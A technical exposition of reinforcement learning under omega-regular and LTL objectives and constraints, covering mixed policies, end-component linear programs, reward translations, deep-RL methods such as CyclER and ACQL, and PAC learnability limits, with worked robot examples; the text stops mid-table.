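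The November 2025 version of their work, *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, allows φ and ψ to be any omega-regular properties. The later version, retitled *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, covers only recurrence, where φ requires infinitely many visits to a set of states F and ψ requires infinitely many visits to a second set F′.

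In an example from the 2025 version, action b leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.4, and the agent must stay safe with probability at least 0.9. If b helps with the objective and the agent faces the choice only once, it should take b with the highest probability the constraint allows. Taking b with probability x creates a risk of 0.4x, which can be at most 0.1, so x can be at most 1/4. An agent that cannot randomise must avoid b entirely.

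The threshold limits the risk averaged over the agent's own random choice. The agent draws b in a quarter of runs, and in those runs the risk is still 40%. A designer who would object to any such run needs a different constraint.

### What a higher threshold costs

Researchers had solved the planning problem for known MDPs much earlier. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that takes any number of omega-regular properties, each with its own probability threshold, decides whether some policy meets them all, and constructs one if it exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but can be doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas.

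In their introductory example, an agent chooses one of three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. By randomising, the agent can achieve any weighted average of these three pairs of probabilities. If target 1 is the objective and target 2 the constraint, the best policies are as follows.

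| Threshold q for target 2 | Best policy | Probability of target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First action | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | First or third, equally likely | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | Third action | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | Second or third, equally likely | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Second action | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 lowers the objective by only 0.1, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes all that is left. A designer therefore benefits from seeing the whole trade-off, known as the Pareto curve, before fixing q. The number of corners on the exact curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate the curve to within a factor of 1 + ε, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε.

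*Multi-Objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) instead has the designer rank the rules. The learner maximises the probability of satisfying the first rule, uses the second to choose among the policies that tie, and so on. In the three-action example, the learner selects the first or second action, depending on the ranking. It never selects the third, because a ranking cannot express "reach target 2 with probability at least 0.5". The designer can still ask for certainty by ranking a rule first, because the best policies then satisfy it with probability one if any policy does.

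### A random choice made only once

Randomising at each step is not always enough. In an example adapted from the later preprint, a robot stands in a dry hall and can either wait or set out. If it sets out, it reaches the delivery point or the wet zone with equal probability, and it cannot leave either one. The robot must maximise its probability of reaching the delivery point (F d) while satisfying the rule that it never enters the wet zone (G ¬w) with probability at least 0.9.

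The robot gets wet as often as it delivers, so it should do each with probability 0.1. It must therefore set out in 20% of runs and wait forever in the rest. No stationary policy achieves this. If the robot sets out with some fixed probability x > 0 at each step, it eventually sets out with certainty and gets wet half the time. If x = 0, it never delivers. A deterministic policy fails too, even with memory, because it either sets out for certain or never does.

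The robot can solve this by making the random choice only once, at the start. It draws "set out" with probability 0.2 and "wait forever" with probability 0.8, and follows the result for the whole run. Such a draw between policies is called a mixture. Each policy is simple, but the robot has to remember which one it drew.

Etessami and colleagues had already found a case that needs both memory and randomness. An agent can circle in one place, which satisfies a first recurrence rule, or leave permanently for another place, which satisfies a second. Each rule must hold with positive probability. If the agent has a fixed, nonzero chance of leaving on each round, it eventually leaves, so the first rule holds with probability 0.

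*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) corrected an earlier paper's claim that randomised stationary policies come arbitrarily close to every achievable combination of average rewards. In the counterexample, the agent receives one reward at every step in the first state and a different reward at every step in the second, which it can never leave. Tossing a coin once at the start to decide whether to stay or move gives expected averages of 0.5 and 0.5, while every stationary policy gives either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1.

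### Two places to visit forever

When rules require repeated visits, mixing deterministic stationary policies can fall short of the optimum. Suppose the hall lies between the charger and the delivery point, and all moves are safe. The robot maximises the probability of G F d, with a threshold of 0.9 on G F c. Under a deterministic stationary policy, it always turns the same way in the hall, so it visits one of the two places forever and never the other. A mixture of such policies must choose the charger with probability at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for deliveries. A robot that alternates between the two places satisfies both rules with certainty.

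The robot can toss a coin each time it is in the hall, which takes it to both places infinitely often with probability 1. Or it can store one bit recording which place it visited last, and go to the other. In the later version, the bit becomes 0 on a visit to F and 1 on a visit to a state that is only in F′, and otherwise keeps its value.

Average rewards do not create this need. If each visit to a place gives a reward of 1, a robot that alternates averages 1/4 from each place, because it spends every second step in the hall. A robot that commits to one place averages 1/2 from it and nothing from the other. Tossing a coin once to choose which place to commit to therefore gives the same expected averages as alternating. Under recurrence, by contrast, a run that divides its time between the two places fully satisfies both rules.

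The later version proves that whenever some policy meets the constraint, there is an optimal policy that mixes two randomised stationary policies. There is also one that mixes two deterministic stationary policies that can use the extra bit. The table compares this result with those for other constrained problems. "Yes" means that the policy class always contains an optimal policy if the problem has a solution. In the two rows about reaching a set, the agent can never leave those sets once it enters them.

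| Problem | One deterministic stationary policy | One randomised stationary policy | Mixture of deterministic ones | Mixture of randomised ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted reward, discounted constraint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reach one set, constraint on reaching another | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average reward, average constraint | No | No | Yes | Yes |
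| Reach one set, constraint on avoiding another | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrence, recurrence constraint | No | No | Only with the extra bit | Yes |

The two reachability rows differ because a robot can satisfy an avoidance rule by waiting, and after waiting it faces the same choice at the next step. If the hall had an action that parked the robot permanently, a stationary policy could park with probability 0.8 and set out with probability 0.2. Adding such an action is also the main step in computing the best policy.

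### The linear program over end components

An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Distinct maximal end components share no states, so each run settles in exactly one of them with probability 1. If that component contains a state from F and a state from F′, moving at random inside it satisfies both rules. The only decisions that affect the two probabilities are therefore which component to settle in and how to get there.

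Wagner and colleagues collapse each maximal end component into a single state. From there, the agent can either take an action that may lead out of the component or take a new action, *stay*, which commits it to remain there forever. *Stay* leads to one of four terminal states, depending on whether the component contains states from F, from F′, from both or from neither.

Let y_C be the probability of committing to component C, and let x_e be the expected number of times the agent takes exit e. What flows into each component has to equal what flows out:

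$$y_C+\sum_{e\,\text{from}\,C}x_e \;=\; \mathbf{1}[\text{the run starts in }C]+\sum_{e}P(C\mid e)\,x_e .$$

States outside every end component get the same equation with y = 0. The linear program maximises the total y_C over components that contain a state from F, subject to the total y_C over components that contain a state from F′ being at least q. All the variables must be non-negative. They are finite because after each exit the agent has some chance of never returning to that component. If its return were certain, the exit would belong to a larger end component.

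Take the original building, where a return from the door to the charger ends in the wet zone with probability 0.1. Suppose the robot must satisfy G F c with probability at least 0.72 and maximises the probability of G F d. The door, the charger and the wet zone are three separate components, with commitment probabilities y_D, y_C and y_W. Let r be the expected number of returns to the charger and g the expected number of trips to the door. The equations are

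$$y_D+r=1+g,\qquad y_C+g=0.9\,r,\qquad y_W=0.1\,r .$$

Eliminating r gives

$$y_D = 1-\frac{y_C}{0.9}-\frac{g}{9},$$

so extra trips only lower the objective. The best solution has g = 0, y_C = 0.72 and r = 0.8, which leaves y_D = 0.2 and y_W = 0.08. The robot should wait at the door forever with probability 0.2, and otherwise return once and stay at the charger. For a threshold above 0.9, the program has no solution.

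The number 0.8 is the probability of ever returning, so the robot has to make this choice only once. If the robot instead returned with probability 0.8 at every step, it would be certain to return eventually. If it then stayed at the charger, it would satisfy G F d with probability 0.

Two policies are enough because the achievable pairs of probabilities form a convex polygon, and the optimum is at a corner on its upper edge or on the line between two such corners. Each of these corners comes from a deterministic stationary policy on the collapsed MDP. In the example, the corners are "wait forever" and "return once and stay".

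Etessami and colleagues use the same idea. For each subset of the rules, their algorithm finds the states from which the agent can satisfy the whole subset with probability 1 and connects them to a terminal state for that subset. This reduces any number of omega-regular rules to a problem of reaching several targets, which a linear program solves. The linear program that Brázdil and colleagues use for average rewards needs a second set of variables for how often the agent takes each action once it has settled into its long-run behavior, because an average depends on those frequencies while an omega-regular rule depends only on what happens infinitely often.

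### Why a sequence of discounted problems can fail

Raising the discount factor towards 1 finds the best average reward when there is no constraint, but the 2025 version points out that this may not work when there is one. The dry hall example shows why.

Suppose the robot earns a reward for each step at the delivery point and pays a cost for each step in the wet zone, both discounted by γ and multiplied by 1 − γ. The undiscounted averages would be the probabilities of delivering and of getting wet. A constrained discounted problem always has an optimal stationary policy, so a standard solver may return one that sets out with probability x at each step. The constraint on the discounted cost is then

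$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma x}{1-\gamma(1-x)}\le 0.1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x\le\frac{1-\gamma}{4\gamma}.$$

The objective grows with x, so the solver chooses the largest permitted value. For γ = 0.99, x is about 0.0025, and the robot waits roughly 400 steps on average before it sets out. For γ = 0.999, the average wait is about 4,000 steps. Each policy meets its discounted constraint exactly, but under each one the robot eventually sets out with probability 1. The true probability of staying dry is therefore 0.5 for every γ below 1, while the rule requires 0.9.

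As γ rises, the policies converge to the policy with x = 0, which never delivers. The solver returns a different randomised policy for every γ, rather than one from a finite list of candidates as in the unconstrained case, and none of these policies is optimal for the original problem.

The problem in this example comes from the form of the policy. If the solver returned a mixture of deterministic policies, the robot would set out at once with probability 0.2/γ and otherwise wait forever. With γ = 0.99, it would get wet with probability 0.101, just above the limit, and the excess would shrink to zero as γ tends to 1.

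### Translating both rules together

Solving the average-reward problem directly avoids the discount, but the designer still has to turn both rules into rewards. The obvious method is to build one of Le and colleagues' reward machines for each rule. Each machine rewards the agent only while it keeps to the actions the machine has assigned. The 2025 version shows that two machines built separately can make the learner choose a worse policy.

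Suppose the robot can work in a yard or at a remote site. The yard has two loops that start at the same gate. Each passes a charger and a delivery point, so either loop satisfies G F d and G F c with certainty. The remote site has a single loop with both facilities, but the robot gets stuck on the way there with probability 0.2. In the yard, the machine for deliveries happens to assign the left loop and the machine for charging the right one.

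| Choice | Average for delivering | Average for charging | True probability of satisfying both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left loop in the yard | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right loop in the yard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote site | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.8 on charging, a robot that stays in the yard must choose the right loop at least 80% of the time, so its average for delivering is at most 0.2. At the remote site, it meets the threshold and averages 0.8 for delivering. The learner therefore sends the robot there, where both rules fail in one run out of five, even though it could satisfy both with certainty in the yard.

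Each machine is correct by itself. For every policy π, some other policy has an average for delivering at least as high as the probability that π satisfies G F d, and the same holds for charging. But these may be two different policies. A correct translation needs one policy π′ that does both:

$$g^{\varphi}_{\pi'}\ge P[\pi\models\varphi]\qquad\text{and}\qquad g^{\psi}_{\pi'}\ge P[\pi\models\psi].$$

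The 2025 version proves that a joint translation can preserve optimality for general omega-regular rules. For recurrence, the later version's collapsed MDP gives a joint translation with four steps:

1. Find the maximal end components.
2. For each one, work out which of the two rules the agent can satisfy by staying inside.
3. Choose one way of staying that satisfies all of those rules together, either by taking random permitted actions or by using the extra bit to alternate.
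4. Once the agent commits to staying, pay 1 per step towards each rule that this behaviour satisfies. Pay nothing before then.

A robot that commits in the yard now earns 1 towards both rules, so the learner prefers the yard to the remote site. More generally, for any policy π, the agent can commit to each component with the probability that π settles there. Its two averages are then at least the two satisfaction probabilities of π. Neither average can exceed the true probability that its rule is satisfied, because the agent earns reward only while it follows a behaviour that satisfies the rule.

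It also matters that each run averages exactly 0 or 1 for each rule. Brázdil and colleagues show what can happen with other averages, using the example of a file server that gives 20% of users a connection of 2,000 kB per second and the rest 20 kB per second. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which no user gets. If runs could have averages between 0 and 1, a constraint of 0.9 could hold because every run averaged 0.9, even if none of them satisfied the rule.

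General omega-regular rules need more care in the second step. In a building where all moves are safe, the robot could satisfy F G c by parking at the charger or F G d by parking at the delivery point, but not both. Both places belong to the same end component, so it isn't enough to check which places the component contains. A product with limit-deterministic automata separates the cases, because the jump that commits the robot to one parking place moves it into a different component of the product.

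After the translation, any method for constrained average rewards can solve the problem. The later version uses a method that returns a mixture of deterministic policies on the collapsed MDP, then converts each policy into one for the original environment. The learner needs only the maximal end components to construct the collapsed states and their rewards, and it can identify these components from samples before its estimates of the transition probabilities are accurate.

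## Do these constraints hold up when neural networks do the learning?

A robot that steers by continuous coordinates or distance readings has too many states to list, so it cannot use planning methods that start by finding the end components. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network, which can estimate values for states the agent has never visited. The automaton is still small and known, so the learner can track its progress through the rule exactly.

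Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, add the rule to the task as a second reward. Let R_π be the discounted task reward of a policy π, and V_π its return for accepting visits under eventual discounting. They want the highest R among the policies with the highest V, so they train the network to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; R_\pi+\lambda V_\pi .$$

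The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight of the rule. The rule takes strict priority, as in Zeitler and colleagues' aircraft experiments, but V is only a proxy for the satisfaction probability. If V is higher for a charger that wears out than for a better one, raising λ only strengthens the preference for the worse one.

### How large the weight must be

Let R_max and R_min be the largest and smallest task rewards per step. Every policy's discounted reward lies between R_min/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so a policy that neglects the rule can gain at most the difference between these two. Now assume that every policy without the highest V falls short of it by more than ε. Neglecting the rule then costs more than λε, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the rule comes first whenever

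$$\lambda>\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)} .$$

For a reward range of 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, λ must exceed 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000.

The theorem uses V without normalising it to between 0 and 1. If the discount at accepting visits is also 0.99, V can reach about 100, so ε = 0.1 is a difference of only 0.001 in the normalised score. A gap of 0.1 in the normalised score would make ε about 10 and reduce the required λ to 10.

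To calculate ε, the designer would have to know the V of the best policy and of the next best, which is what the learner is trying to find. A finite set of policies always has a gap between these two values, but a neural network's weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and often V can too. For example, if a robot abandons its charger with probability p at each step, we can bring its V as close to the highest V as we like by making p small enough, so ε is 0 and the formula gives no finite λ.

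The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose this robot starts at the charger, earns 1 for every step at the door after it leaves, and both discount factors are 0.99. Then

$$R+\lambda V=\frac{99\,p+0.99\,\lambda}{0.01+0.99\,p},$$

which falls as p grows if λ is above about 1.01. With λ = 2, the best policy is never to leave, even though there is no gap.

The theorem also assumes that some policy maximizes the weighted sum. In the workshop example, no policy does, whatever the value of λ, because every policy that is certain to deliver has the same V and each postponement adds reward.

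Shah and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune. They suggest raising it until the agent follows the rule well enough.

### No reward until the circuit is complete

FlatWorld, one of the test environments, is a plane with red, green, yellow and blue regions. The agent must keep visiting red, green and yellow forever and never enter blue. It also earns a task reward of 1 whenever it visits one of several small purple areas.

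Under the plain acceptance reward, the agent gets no reward for following the rule until it completes a circuit of all three regions while avoiding blue. An untrained agent moves almost at random and rarely completes one, but it soon finds purple areas. It then gets better at collecting purple rewards, which makes a full circuit even less likely. Increasing λ does not help at this stage because it multiplies a reward of zero.

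Voloshin and colleagues had proposed LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER) as a partial remedy in 2023. Because the automaton's state does not affect how the robot moves, the learner can copy each recorded step once for every automaton state and work out what the automaton would have done. If the robot enters yellow, the automaton's state in one copy indicates that the robot has already visited red and green, so the step completes the circuit and earns the reward. The network can therefore learn the last leg before the robot has ever completed the first two. For methods that learn from whole trajectories, such as PPO, the learner copies the trajectory with a different starting state for the automaton.

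This sped up learning in every environment they tested except a driving simulator. Those experiments had no competing task reward.

### Credit for part of a circuit

Shah and colleagues' own method, Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), also rewards partial progress:

1. Before training, a graph search lists the automaton's paths from its initial state to an accepting state, and from one accepting visit to the next. It leaves out paths that contain unnecessary loops.
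2. The agent records a trajectory in the environment.
3. For each listed path with n transitions, the learner credits 1/n to each step that makes one of those transitions for the first time since the last accepting visit.
4. When the agent reaches an accepting state or the trajectory ends, the learner keeps the path with the highest total credit and pays its credits as rewards for the steps that earned them.
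5. After an accepting visit, the learner clears the record of transitions and starts again.

In their four-step example, the agent starts outside the regions, enters red at the second step, crosses open ground at the third and enters green at the fourth. The automaton tracks the regions in the order red, green, yellow, but it can skip ahead if the agent is in several at once.

| Path to the accepting state | Credit for red | Credit for green | Total |
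|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and yellow all at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, then green and yellow together | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

CyclER gives a reward of 2/3, whereas the plain acceptance reward gives nothing. The designer does not need to know that green and yellow do not overlap, because the agent's experience favours the path it can follow.

The record of transitions, which the network receives as part of its input, stops the agent from earning the same credit repeatedly. Without it, the agent could collect credit forever by going round any loop in the automaton that shares transitions with an accepting path but never reaches an accepting state.

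A completed circuit still earns a total of 1, so the shaped return remains close to the original one. Suppose there is a step M after which no failing run, under any policy, visits an accepting state. Shah and colleagues prove that the normalised shaped return is then within ε of the satisfaction probability if the discount at accepting visits is at least (1 − ε)^{1/(M+1)}. For ε = 0.05 and M = 1,000, the discount must be at least 0.99995. But a charger that breaks with probability 0.001 after each use can last for any number of charges, so no such M exists even for a single policy that keeps using it.

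If the robot knows its distance to each region, CyclER can also reward every move towards the next one. Without these distances, it offers little help with rules that have few intermediate steps. For the parking rule F G c, for example, it gives the same reward as the older methods.

### More circuits for less task reward

Shah and colleagues trained policies with PPO in FlatWorld and two simulated robot environments. In Zones, the robot must keep visiting four coloured regions, and it loses task reward in hazard areas. In Buttons, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and it earns task reward in bonus areas. They tuned λ separately for each method. Two of the baselines, TLTL and BHNR, use distances to score how close a stretch of behaviour comes to satisfying a formula. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per test run, then the average task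 reward.

| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| LCER without task reward in training | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 / −4.0 | 0.0 / 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 / −0.8 | 0.0 / 35.8 |

When LCER trained on both rewards, it never reached an accepting state in these tests, even with λ = 1,000. Removing the task reward helped in two environments, but LCER still completed fewer circuits than CyclER, so distraction by the task reward was only part of the problem. Following the rule lowered task reward in every environment. CyclER earned about 24 less than LCER in Zones, 58 less in FlatWorld and 88 less in Buttons, though LCER's task reward varied widely in the last two.

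CyclER did take the task reward into account. When Shah and colleagues trained it in FlatWorld on the rule alone, it collected 27.4 in task reward and made 2.2 accepting visits. When they trained it on both the rule and the task reward, it collected 45.3 and made 2.0 accepting visits.

In FlatWorld, the agent's behavior changed abruptly as λ increased. At λ = 100 it made no accepting visits and earned a task reward of 62.7, and at λ = 200 its task reward was 69.6. At λ = 300 it made 2.0 accepting visits and earned 37.2, and at λ = 400 it made 2.1 and earned 34.3. A designer who raised λ in small steps would therefore see almost no progress before the agent began to follow the rule.

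The main FlatWorld experiment also used λ = 400, but its task reward was 45.3 instead of 34.3, so small differences between neighbouring values of λ may be noise. With a task discount of 0.98 and a reward range of 1, the theorem covers λ = 400 only if the gap ε is more than 0.125. The gap in FlatWorld is unknown.

All these results are counts of accepting visits in finite test runs, which do not measure the satisfaction probability. An agent that completes two circuits and then drives into blue has the same count as one that completes two and is on its way to a third. In one FlatWorld test, an agent trained with LCER on the rule alone completed a circuit, turned back and made no clear progress towards another. Voloshin and colleagues described finding a learned policy's satisfaction probability as an open problem outside finite state and action spaces.

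### Safety as the constraint, progress as the goal

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) present ACQL, an algorithm that splits the rule into a safety condition and a progress condition for each automaton state. The safety condition forbids every label that would lead to a state with no path to acceptance. The progress condition lists the places the agent can visit to advance in the automaton, and the network receives these as its current goals.

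This lets the safety constraint change during the task. For example, if the robot must stay dry until it delivers and then go to its charger, w is forbidden before the delivery and allowed afterwards. The method covers only rules that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, so it can handle G F c but not the parking rule F G c.

ACQL trains one network to predict reward and another to predict the lowest value that a safety signal will reach during the rest of the run. A negative value means a violation. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted minimum is above a limit, normally 0. If no action qualifies, it picks the one with the highest predicted minimum.

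Manganaris and colleagues prefer this to a sum of costs because the network only has to learn whether a violation will occur. But in a random environment, the limit of 0 is lenient. Suppose the signal is +1 in safe states and −1 in unsafe ones, and a policy breaks the rule with probability p. The expected minimum of the signal is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is above 0 for any p below one half. To keep p below 0.01, the designer would need a limit of 0.98. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, the minimum has a single value, and its sign shows exactly whether the policy breaks the rule.

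The agent also needs frequent rewards for progress. After a failed attempt, ACQL uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels the trajectory as if the place the agent reached had been its goal, so the agent still learns how to get there.

Manganaris and colleagues tested three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". Each policy trained for 5 million steps, and test episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates in percent for ACQL and then for the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step.

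| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 83.8 / 98.8 | 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 91.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8 / 100 | 92.5 / 92.5 | 98.8 / 76.2 |
| One goal, with a forbidden region | 100 / 0 | 95.0 / 15.0 | 85.0 / 8.8 |
| Two goals, with a region forbidden until the first | 60.0 / 0 | 97.5 / 0 | 87.5 / 0 |
| Endless loop, with a forbidden region | 62.5 / 0 | 82.5 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 |

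The Logical Options Framework could usually reach its goals, but even with large penalties, it did not learn to avoid the forbidden region reliably. A second baseline, which ended training episodes at any violation, succeeded in less than 4% of episodes on every task but one. It mostly failed even where no region was forbidden, so its failures are weak evidence about whether ending episodes early teaches safety.

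Averaged over all tasks except the loop, ACQL's success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9% without hindsight replay. On tasks with safety constraints, replacing the minimum with a discounted sum of costs lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 4.6%. Manganaris and colleagues also ran a policy on a real robot arm in a storage cabinet, but its task was to visit three places once each.

In the loop task, a finite episode counts as a success if the robot stays safe and completes at least one loop. The robots earned a reward at each accepting step and averaged between 0.9 and 2.4 rewards per episode, so they completed at most 2.4 loops on average.

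Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL converges in finite MDPs with tables of values, but the proof does not cover the neural networks they use. ACQL also has no separate task reward. Safety is the constraint, and the objective is progress through the rule, discounted at every step. ACQL therefore cannot require a robot to keep recharging while the robot earns money from deliveries.

### Most other deep methods make the rule the whole task

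*DeepLTL* trains one policy to follow many rules, including ones it has not seen in training. It breaks each rule into a sequence of places to reach and avoid. During training, the agent earns 1 for completing a sequence and loses 1 for entering a place it should avoid. On six recurrence tasks, the agent made 1.3 to 2.6 times as many accepting visits per episode as GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that combines policies for separate goals. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) also trains a single policy over many rules, with no other objective.

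*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) tackles sparse rewards in another way, by replacing the automaton's all-or-nothing transitions with gradual ones. The learner can then calculate how a small change in its actions would change the reward. Returns were up to twice those of methods with ordinary transitions, but the approach requires a simulator that supports such calculations.

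*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate task reward. An automaton monitors violations, and the learner turns them into costs with a Lagrange multiplier. This method reduced violations in Zones and in the driving simulator CARLA while task performance remained competitive. However, costs for violations can enforce only the safety part of a rule.

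Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, treat avoiding forbidden regions as a hard constraint. With their method, GenZ-LTL, the agent pursues one goal at a time and switches to another if the current one takes too long. The method learns a multiplier that varies by state instead of a single λ, so the penalty can be high near a forbidden region and low elsewhere.

| Method | Separate task reward | What must keep happening | What must never happen |
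|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | Yes | Reward weighted by λ | No further reward for the rule after a violation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Not enforceable by violation costs | Cost with a multiplier |
| ACQL | No | Objective | Limit on the expected minimum |
| GenZ-LTL | No | Objective | Constraint in each state |
| DeepLTL | No | Objective | Penalty of 1 and end of episode |

Guo and colleagues also tested endless tasks for longer than most, using episodes ten times as long as those in training. On three tasks in which a simulated robot moves among coloured regions, GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden region in 3% to 7% of episodes, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL and 13% to 40% for GCRL-LTL. In episodes without a violation, GenZ-LTL also made about 1.8 times as many accepting visits as either of the other methods on one of these tasks, and more than twice as many on another.

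Even a low violation rate per episode can mean certain failure in the long run. If each further episode-length stretch carried an independent 7% risk, the robot would have about a 52% chance of breaking the rule within ten stretches and would be certain to break it eventually, like the delivery robot that shuttles forever. But the regions' positions are random, so the violations may come mainly from a few difficult layouts, and the robot might be safe indefinitely in the others. Both cases could produce the same overall violation rate for a task.

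## What can be guaranteed when the transition probabilities are unknown?

Learning, like testing, cannot rule out a failure that is too rare to show up in the data, even in a tiny environment where the learner keeps an exact table of values. A robot that stays at a charger is certain to satisfy G F c if the charger never breaks, but certain to violate it if each charge has a 0.0001 chance of breaking the charger for good.

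The chance of seeing no breakage in N charges is 0.9999^N. To see at least one with 95% confidence, the robot needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000$$

charges. After 10,000 charges, it still has a 37% chance of having seen nothing unusual. A rare transition can also help. If the robot can leave the wet zone with probability 0.0001 at each step, it never gets stuck for good, and shuttling between door and charger satisfies G F c with probability 1 instead of 0.

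### Three kinds of promise

Alur and colleagues distinguish three promises about learning from a rule:

- An *optimality-preserving translation* turns the rule into a reward without using the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability.
- An algorithm *converges in the limit* if, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of the policies it outputs tend to the best possible value.
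- A *PAC guarantee* (short for "probably approximately correct") fixes the number of samples N in advance. After N samples, the algorithm outputs a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

Le and colleagues translate omega-regular objectives into average-reward objectives in a way that preserves optimality. They also show that solving a sequence of discounted problems leads to an optimal policy in the limit. Neither result gives an engineer a point at which to stop training, as a PAC guarantee would.

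### Why no discounted reward is right everywhere

For the delivery rule F d, Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward is an optimality-preserving translation. In a robot version of their example, the robot can take a shortcut, which may leave it stuck, or wait for a lift, which takes it to the delivery point whenever it comes. The designer has to choose the reward and the discount factor first. The proof then picks the probabilities:

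1. Suppose the shortcut always works and the lift never comes. Only the shortcut satisfies the rule, so a successful shortcut must have a higher return than endless waiting.
2. Because of discounting, rewards after some step t are too small to close this gap. Now let the lift come with a fixed probability at each step, so low that it almost never arrives before step t. The return for waiting hardly changes.
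3. Let the shortcut fail very occasionally. Its expected return falls slightly but remains the higher of the two.

Waiting now satisfies F d with certainty and the shortcut does not, but the shortcut still has the higher expected discounted reward. For example, suppose the reward is 1 on delivery and γ = 0.99. A one-step shortcut that works 99.9% of the time scores 0.989, while waiting for a lift that comes with probability 0.0001 per step scores 0.0098. Waiting scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9999999, and even then the shortcut would score higher again if the lift were slow enough. The proof does not depend on how the designer calculates the reward, so it also covers reward machines and rewards that depend on the whole history.

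Alur and colleagues note that the proof adapts to safety rules. Suppose one action gets the robot wet at once with probability 0.999 and otherwise keeps it dry forever. A second action takes it to a room that floods with probability 0.0001 at each step. The first action satisfies G ¬w (the robot never gets wet) with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0, but with γ = 0.99 the second has a much lower discounted cost.

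A designer can also alter the environment. The sink scheme does this by adding a state, but its parameter has to exceed an unknown threshold. Alur and colleagues call a translation from rules to rewards *robust* if nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the rule. They proved that no robust translation from safety rules to discounted rewards exists if each step of the altered environment uses at most one step of the original.

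Small errors in the transition probabilities have only a small effect on discounted returns. If a room that never floods starts to flood with probability 0.0001 per step, the discounted cost of staying there rises from 0 to about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, but the probability of staying dry forever drops from 1 to 0.

### Two environments that look the same

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if there is a horizon H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Stay dry for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but F d, G ¬w and G F c are not.

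The impossibility argument uses two environments. In a robot version, a robot stands in a hall with two stiff doors. Each attempt to open a door succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays in the hall. The left door leads to the delivery point in environment 1, and the right door does in environment 2. In each environment, the other door leads to an empty room. The robot can't leave the delivery point or the empty room once it enters.

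In either environment, a robot that always tries the correct door satisfies F d with certainty. But every policy eventually gets the robot through a door, and each door leads to delivery in exactly one of the two environments. A policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so for ε below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both.

Until a door opens, the learner's records are equally likely in both environments. If it has to choose a policy from such records, it fails with probability at least one half in at least one environment. After N samples, the chance that no door has opened is at least (1 − p)^N, so a PAC guarantee requires

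$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

With δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples for p = 0.01, about 23,000 for p = 0.0001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. The number of states and actions is the same in every case, so no N calculated from those numbers alone is always enough. A simulator that can sample any state does not help, because all the uncertainty is about the doors.

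Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary by changing the labels. For each such formula, there is a pattern of labels that would give one verdict if the robot repeated it forever, but the robot can get the opposite verdict by abandoning the pattern after any number of repetitions. They label the hall with the repeating pattern, one room with labels that continue it, and the other room with labels that break it.

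| Rule | Label in the hall | Label in the good room | Label in the bad room |
|---|---|---|---|
| F d | none | d | none |
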